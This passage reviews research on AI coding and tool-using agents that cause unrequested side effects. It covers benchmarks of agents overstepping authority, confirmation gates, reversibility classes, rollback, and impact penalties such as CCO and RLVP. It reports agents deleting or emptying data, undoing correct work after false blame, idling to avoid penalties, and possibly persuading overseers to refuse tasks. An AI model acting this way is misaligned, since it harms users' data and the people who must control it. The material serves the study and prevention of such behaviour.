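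*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tasks that an agent completes correctly while also doing damage. One task asks for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if it is run again. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file after the merge, which the user never asked for. One hidden program checks whether the task was completed, and another checks for the damage.

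| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| All four | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These rates are so high partly because Chen and colleagues included only tasks on which an agent had already done damage. They had a language model reword ordinary shell-scripting requests, leaving more unsaid or giving the agent more discretion, until a weaker agent completed the task and did damage. They then kept the 150 best of 1,046 such tasks, as rated by two models. When people checked a sample of 25, they judged 21 valid.

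The other benchmarks also use situations that encourage an agent to do too much, so none of these percentages estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that an agent can be very good at finishing tasks and still do things nobody asked for.

### Training and written rules

Developers can train a model to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI, for example, trained some of its Codex coding models alongside a simulated user who edited the same files, and rewarded them for not undoing those edits. Such training doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. Outsiders can't easily measure its effect, however, because public benchmarks compare finished models that differ in many ways. Claude Opus 5 did less damage than Opus 4.8 on VeriHarm-Bench, but the comparison can't show whether training on side effects was the reason.

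Training that focuses on harmful outcomes may also miss much of the problem. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs where this would do direct harm and in 20.8% where it would not. The researchers suggest that current training may teach models to avoid harm more than to stay within what the user authorised. But the gap is only about three points, so the prospect of harm had little effect on the agents.

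A user can instead write down what the agent may touch. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared pairs of harmless coding requests that differed only in whether they stated the authorised scope. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model they compared.

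Qu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for stating the limits in the request, so that they can't test whether an agent would infer them. For a user who wants to prevent damage, it is encouraging that one sentence stating the limits was enough, but that sentence protects only what someone thought to mention. General rules have a different weakness. SABENCH's instruction to ask about ambiguous requests works only if the model notices the ambiguity.

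### Asking before acting

A confirmation rule requires the agent to ask a person before certain actions. Products that do this seem to overstep less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In that test OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took far fewer unrequested actions than more permissive agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. The products differ in other ways, so the confirmation rule may not explain the whole gap.

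Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own runs. Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authority 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The overall rate of 19.2% implies that agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Those runs may also differ from the others in ways that make overstepping less likely.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* contains a more direct test, because it compares the same models on the same tasks with and without a rule. The test used 115 of the riskier tasks, including all the ambiguous ones. A confirmation rule required the agent to ask before making any change that people outside the organisation would see or changing anything the user had not named. A preview rule required it to list all its intended changes first.

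| Model | Rule | Runs with unauthorised changes | Runs with unauthorised changes visible outside | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 18.3% | 12.2% | 95.7% |
| | confirmation | 5.2% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 6.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 25.2% | 15.7% | 93.9% |
| | confirmation | 12.2% | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| | preview | 20.0% | 9.6% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | none | 24.3% | 14.8% | 97.4% |
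| | confirmation | 7.0% | 1.7% | 84.3% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 7.0% | 95.7% |

The confirmation rule removed between half and three-quarters of the violations and nearly all of those that outsiders could see. The preview rule had smaller drawbacks, but its effect was statistically clear only for Qwen.

The confirmation rule reduces task completion more than the last column shows, since the 45 ambiguous tasks count as achieved whatever the agent does. The whole reduction comes from the other 70 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed about 65 without the rule and 46 with it. The loss would be smaller with a real user, because SABENCH ends the run when the agent asks a question, whereas a user would answer and the agent could carry on. The user would then mostly lose time, and how much that matters depends on how often the agent interrupts.

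A prompt can only tell the agent to ask, whereas a gate in the harness blocks the call whatever the agent decides. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate on tasks where an agent finishes a job correctly and is then blamed for a fault it did not cause. For example, a manager blames an error on a certificate setting that a website needs for secure connections. The agent has records showing that somebody approved the setting, but it can't reach the outside system that would settle the matter, so it should leave the setting alone and ask for evidence. Across 365 tasks, agents running in Claude Code damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs, depending on the model.

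Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses. A written rule required the agent to have new evidence that anyone could check before undoing verified work. A gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. A triggered gate did the same, but only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was accepting blame or ignoring evidence. The table gives the share of runs with damage and a score from 0 to 100 for how fully agents accepted the false blame.

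| Safeguard | Runs with damage | Acceptance of false blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 37.57 |
| Written evidence rule | 13.15% | 16.32 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 21.62 |
| Triggered gate | 10.82% | 17.09 |

The gate, which the agent could not override, reduced damage by about 72%, but a single written rule given at the right moment did nearly as well, at 69%. The triggered gate depended on signals from the benchmark itself, so a developer who wanted to use it would need their own detector.

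Every accusation in these tasks is false, so an agent that refused to change anything afterwards would score perfectly on avoiding damage. The results do not show how often the gate would block a needed repair. Mao and colleagues say their design could extend to justified complaints. The gate also failed in about one run in eight, presumably because it did not recognise some destructive calls or accepted weak evidence. These experiments are a reason to be cautious about the PocketOS agent's confession, since language-model agents often accept blame whether or not they deserve it.

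### Sorting tools by whether their effects can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of calls for determining which ones a gate should stop. R0 calls only read. R1 calls make changes the user can reverse exactly, and R2 calls make changes that leave a limited difference the user accepts. R3 and R4 cover worse cases. Any call that deliberately delivers content to outsiders is R4, even if somebody can delete the message later, and so is any call the system doesn't recognise. By default, the gate asks for approval for everything from R2 upwards.

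Exact reversal requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the user can restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition, because the data still existed but only Railway could restore it.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. They rated 333 tools R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 R4. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the reviewed ratings matched the drafts for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could undo it.

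To test the gate, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs and noted where it would have requested approval. In 29 runs they could identify the action through which planted instructions had succeeded. The gate would have requested approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any write would have done so for about 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web pages the agent had read as a possible source of leaks. On 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. One hope for sorting tools into five classes was that it would reduce interruptions, but it did not. No agent actually ran with the gate, so nobody knows what an agent would have done after a refusal.

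Other proposals treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) describes a graded measure and contrasts it with classical planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Waghmare and Sufi explain that its system looks for such a sequence and rejects a call whose score is too low. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for a whole task. The ratio depends on the tools available, so it is known before the agent starts.

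### Snapshots and rollback

If the system saves a copy first, the agent can act and somebody can undo the result later. *Parallax* (2026) describes Chronicle, a component that takes a snapshot before any action it classes as destructive, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database. Railway's 48-hour delay has a similar effect, since the data stays in place during that time.

In research on agents that run continuously, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Recovering a payment is much harder than removing a false entry from an agent's memory, and the survey found this harder kind of rollback to be even rarer. For processes with several steps, some systems prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order if something fails.

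Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. In 48 small file-recovery tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared restoring the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since, and merging the old version with later edits. Restoring the whole file brought back the agent's starting point but erased others' later edits. Merging preserved later work in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it, so deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased the row.

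Naiff and Goel raised the same problem with offsetting. A penalty on distance from the starting state would reward deleting that table, because the database would then look exactly as it did before the agent acted.

The documented way to undo a change can also fail. In their draft, Waghmare and Sufi rated a git commit as exactly reversible because git's soft reset command undoes it. But when the commit completed a pending merge, the reset did not restore the merge state.

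### Penalising irreversibility and guarding against it

These safeguards share an aim with relative reachability, which penalises an agent for states it can no longer reach, and Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent. With a confirmation gate, however, a person judges each action as it comes up, so nobody has to find a safe λ in advance. This takes the person's attention, and a tired user may approve a deletion without reading it.

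A gate also needs only a list of tools, which is far easier to produce than a model of every reachable state. But many agents can do almost anything through a single tool, the command line, so Waghmare and Sufi let a call's class depend on its arguments. Someone still has to write the rules for classifying calls, and the agent may find a route they don't cover. The PocketOS agent, for example, used an endpoint that lacked the delay Railway had built into its dashboard.

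Sent messages are the clearest case that rollback can't handle, because restoring a saved copy of the mailbox doesn't erase what a client has read. In SABENCH, 169 of the 337 runs with collateral damage had effects that people outside the organisation could see. A penalty on lost states would also miss these effects if its states described only the mailbox, since deleting the sent copy would seem to restore everything. It could count the message as permanent only if the state included what the client knows. *Parallax* recommends human approval before such actions, and the confirmation results above support this, since GPT-5.4 made no unauthorised changes visible to outsiders under that rule.

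Reading can also lead to harm. Opening a file of passwords changes nothing, so a simple reversibility test puts the call in the safest class, but a later call could send the contents somewhere. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's gate raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

An action that is easy to undo can also do harm. In Mao and colleagues' certificate example, an agent that removes the setting can put it back by editing one file. Until the setting is restored, nobody can connect to the website securely, and all 60 simulated connections fail. If the system had saved a copy of the file, a gate that checked only the file would probably allow the edit. Undiscounted relative reachability would not penalise the edit either, because the agent could still reach the state with the setting restored.

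On the scale of evidence, written instructions are at the fourth grade (tested in large environments or benchmarks). Confirmation before risky actions and delayed deletion are at the fifth (in use in deployed systems), since OpenHands relies on confirmation and Railway on delayed deletion. Reversibility classes are at the first grade (argued), because no agent has yet been shown to do less damage with them than without them. These benchmarks can't be used to grade training against destructive actions, because none of them compares the same model with and without that training.

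## Impact penalties applied to language-model agents

A confirmation gate requires a person's attention every time it stops a call. An impact penalty could account for an action's effects without human input, but AUP measures impact through Q-values, which nobody can compute for an agent that reads email and writes code. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, uses scores from other models instead. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), involves no training and only affects which of the agent's proposed actions the system carries out.

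### Scores in place of Q-values

At each step, the main model proposes a few actions and gives each a usefulness score, $U(s,a)$. One of the candidates is always a baseline $a_0$, a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several evaluators, usually smaller models, then score every candidate on something like honesty or safety. If $q_i$ is the score from evaluator $i$, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

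The system carries out the candidate with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, choosing the baseline if there is a tie. The penalty is the same as AUP's, except that it uses evaluator scores instead of Q-values and has no scaling term.

Suppose a character in a text game needs a key. The main model scores stealing it at 8 and asking for it, the baseline, at 5. Five evaluators all score asking at 9, and they score stealing at 8, 3, 8, 4 and 6. The penalty for stealing is the sum of the differences, 1 + 6 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 16, so the agent asks for the key once λ reaches 3/16, or about 0.19.

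The penalty only requires the evaluators to score a harmful action differently from the baseline, even if they disagree on the best action. But because it uses absolute differences, it also penalises actions that score better than the baseline. If all five evaluators gave a third option 10 and the baseline 7, the option's penalty would be 15, the same as if they had all given it 4. AUP penalises gains in ability in order to discourage power-seeking, but that reason doesn't apply to a higher honesty score.

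### Letting λ adjust itself

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a designer who tunes λ by hand could step over the safe range. In CCO, λ changes after every step the agent takes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss, which is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the step size η and α, the tolerable share of steps with violations. If both are 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a safe step, so nine safe steps offset one violation.

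Suppose the agent can steal the key on every step and λ starts at 0. The agent steals three times, which raises λ to 0.27. It then asks nine times, until λ has fallen to 0.18, and steals again. From then on it steals once every ten steps. The agent keeps crossing the edge of the safe range because λ keeps falling until the agent steals again. The designer controls how often this happens.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $T$ steps is at most

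$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar\lambda$ is a value at which the agent chooses the baseline in every state. The proof adds up all the updates, which shows that the average loss exceeds α by exactly $(\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. λ can never climb more than η above $\bar\lambda$, because the agent then takes only harmless baseline actions and λ falls. The excess therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In the example, the agent steals 12 times in the first 100 steps, and the bound is 12.9%.

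The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. However, it depends on three assumptions about the system:

- The baseline action never causes a loss. This fails for the agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing leads to a crash.
- The system observes the loss after every step. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to $D$ steps adds at most $D/T$ to the bound, so a 10-step delay could add ten percentage points over 100 steps. Random errors in the observed loss average out, but a detector that consistently misses violations can raise the true rate permanently.
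- Every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero. If the evaluators can't tell a harmful action from the baseline, no value of λ will stop it. Each time the agent takes that action, λ rises, so the penalty could end up blocking harmless actions while the harmful one continues.

Weak evaluators can make the penalty too small even when it stays positive. In the key example, if every score could be wrong by one point, the penalty for stealing could drop from 16 to 8, because errors in the baseline's scores count too. The agent would then steal for any λ below 3/8.

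The update rule, as printed, also lets λ fall below zero after a long safe period, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. A floor of zero prevents this and leaves the upper bound intact, and Overman and Bayati used one in their coding experiment.

### Results in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of choose-your-own-adventure text games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. Overman and Bayati used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as evaluators to score actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations above that minimum, so the agent was not penalised for violations it could not avoid. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

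| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations were close to the target in both games. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs, which didn't give the extra term in the bound time to shrink. Their claim that CCO preserves reward holds for the first game at the loosest target. In the second game, the agent earned 21% less at that target than without a penalty, and at the 5% target it earned 27% less in both games.

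The games are a better test of the update rule than of the evaluators. Another instance of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations of every available action, and the researchers used these counts both to pick the baseline and to calculate the loss. A system with that information could choose the most useful action among those with the fewest violations, and would need neither evaluators nor λ. The violation rates in the table are also the model's own judgements, so they leave out anything it failed to recognise as a violation. The count can exceed 1 when an action breaks several rules, whereas the proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

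In a separate coding experiment, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger model that sometimes had harmful instructions. The share of harmful changes that passed review also stayed near the target.

### Comparison with a fixed λ

Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with AUP in a gridworld they designed to show the advantage of adjusting λ. The agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid to a goal and harms any creatures in the cells it enters. The creatures multiply in summer and die back in winter, in a 50-step cycle. The evaluators are real Q-values for eight auxiliary rewards, each for avoiding harm to one species. The AUP baseline uses the same penalty as CCO, without AUP's usual scaling term, and fixes λ at 0.2.

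Over five runs of 1,000 steps, the agent with the fixed λ harmed something on 22.5% of steps and CCO did so on 22.9%. CCO earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed λ, and its violation rate varied much less between runs. In two separate 70-step runs, the agent with the fixed λ caused 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter, while CCO caused 61 and 55. CCO was more careful when there were many creatures around and explored more when there were few.

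Total harm across those two runs, though, was 116 for CCO and 107 for the fixed λ. Overman and Bayati call the additional winter harm lower-stakes because each cell contains fewer creatures, but the totals already account for that. CCO's loss treats a step that harms one creature the same as a step that harms ten, so the method controls how often the agent does harm but not how much.

CCO controls a long-run rate, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare disasters, which also need monitoring of individual actions. For example, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day with a target rate of 0.1% could delete one database every day and still meet its target. CCO raises λ only after the deletion, which is too late for a company like PocketOS.

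### Penalising steps during training

CCO filters a model's actions without changing the model. A developer could instead add a penalty during training, but research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly tested agents after training, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for bad steps along the way. For example, an agent that makes phone calls for people might resolve a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or skipping a required check, and a reward for the outcome alone would not discourage this.

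RLVP extends a common way of training language models, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts at fixing a bug all fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them also deletes a directory, and the penalty for this is 1, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with an average of −0.25, so the model learns to avoid the deletion even though no attempt succeeded. RLVP applies the penalty to the text of the offending command, and also gives the model a small credit for specific good steps, such as making a required check first.

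RLVP uses a program to check each action against rules that people wrote, with no baseline or deviation measure. It therefore protects only what somebody thought to list, which makes it closer to a specific penalty for breaking a vase than to an impact penalty. But the rules are easy to check and hard to cheat. Li and Shi identified the rules by hand and leave automatic discovery as an open problem.

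Li and Shi tested RLVP on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with a small model (Qwen3-4B) and five training runs per method. Agents trained only on outcomes broke 3.71 rules per episode, and agents trained with RLVP broke 0.66. RLVP agents also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for outcome-only agents, so they weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing. RLVP agents completed 9.7% of the tasks and outcome-only agents completed 12.2%, a difference within the noise. Both rates are too low to show whether the penalty reduces the performance of a capable agent. Li and Shi have not yet tested the method on a live phone agent.

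### The inaction trap

Li and Shi warn that a penalty on its own teaches an agent to do nothing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, which a program checked step by step. When the training penalised invalid steps and gave no reward for progress or for finishing the proof, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid invalid steps is to attempt no steps. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in only one run of three. Three other versions of the training, which had no penalty, kept learning in every run.

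SafeLife agents had the same problem, standing still when λ was large. A reward for finishing the task does not always prevent this. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, for a reward of 1, and breaks two rules per attempt on average. An attempt is then worth 0.1 − 2λ on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent is better off idle if λ is above 0.05. Without a reward for success, it is better off idle at any positive λ.

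Li and Shi recommend four things to avoid this trap:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
- Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct alternative, if necessary by showing it a few scripted examples, and base the rules on actions it can't fake.

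In Li and Shi's ablations, only the full combination reliably produced agents that both finished their tasks and followed the rules. Li and Shi also phase out the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules. Turner and colleagues did the reverse in SafeLife, raising λ gradually so that the agent could learn the task first. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly describes how an agent penalised strongly for excessive tool use early in training may learn to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

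Li and Shi's last recommendation is not to use a model's judgement as the penalty. They tested this in a simulated customer-service task, where a small model judged its own steps in place of the rules. The judge caught every violation that the rules caught, and about 94% of the steps it flagged were real violations. But agents trained on its judgements never completed the task and broke 0.94 rules per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the rules. Li and Shi blame this failure on the judge's few false alarms. Even with the rules, the reported average and spread imply that only one run in three learned the task.

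This result is a reason to be careful about training an agent on the scores of CCO's evaluators. In CCO as tested, the main model was not trained on those scores, so it had no opportunity to learn to fool the evaluators.

### Low impact as one term in a proof

Nayebi (2025) instead makes the penalty weight so large that no task reward can outweigh it. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. It plays a game in which it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Neither the agent nor the person sees the whole state of the world.

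The low-impact goal is a form of AUP for an agent that can't be sure what state it is in. Let $b$ be the agent's probability distribution over states before a move, and $b'$ its distribution after the move and the person's reply. Each of $k$ auxiliary functions scores every state between 0 and 1. If $m_i$ is the average score from function $i$ under $b$, and $m'_i$ is its average under $b'$, the penalty is

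$$\frac{|m_1 - m'_1| + |m_2 - m'_2| + \dots + |m_k - m'_k|}{k}$$

Suppose one function is 1 if the off-switch works, and another is 1 if the power is on. An agent cuts a cable, and its confidence that the switch works falls from 95% to 20%. If its belief about the power doesn't change, the penalty is the average of the two changes, (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375. Like CCO, this version doesn't require Q-values.

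Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero if the weights on its goals are far enough apart. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible nonzero impact is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions. Any nonzero impact then lowers the weighted total by at least 2.1, which is more than the 2 that the task can make up.

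This solves the problem of choosing λ, but it removes the trade-off that impact penalties were meant to allow. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that would break eggs for an omelette but spare the vase. Nayebi's agent could not break the eggs if doing so changed the value of any auxiliary function. The proof assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message that leads to zero impact. If carrying out the approved task changes one of the auxiliary values, such a message may not exist, and by the paper's definitions the agent could then do better by choosing true statements that persuade the person to refuse.

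The theorem also covers agents that learn the five goals imperfectly. Their chance of failure is at most a constant times the combined error in learning and planning, and the constant depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so an agent with a combined error of 0.01 could fail up to 11% of the time. Almost all of that 11% comes from the low-impact goal, which has the smallest margin. Increasing its weight would widen the margin but would also magnify any error in measuring impact.

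The guarantee for longer tasks is weaker. Without further measures, its conditions can hold only if the agent's discount factor is below 1/3, or lower still if the smallest possible impact is small. The AUP experiments used discount factors of 0.97 to 0.996. For agents with higher discount factors than the conditions allow, the proof relies on limiting the size of the rewards. It also requires any agent the first one creates to inherit the same five goals. This would rule out Armstrong's helper, but an attacker who rewrites the goals could still remove the protection. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

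The paper calls its framework implementable and suggests how a developer could measure each goal in a language model, but it reports no experiments.

CCO and RLVP have been tested in large environments or benchmarks, which puts them at the fourth grade on the scale of evidence. Nayebi's low-impact term is supported by proof, which puts it at the second.
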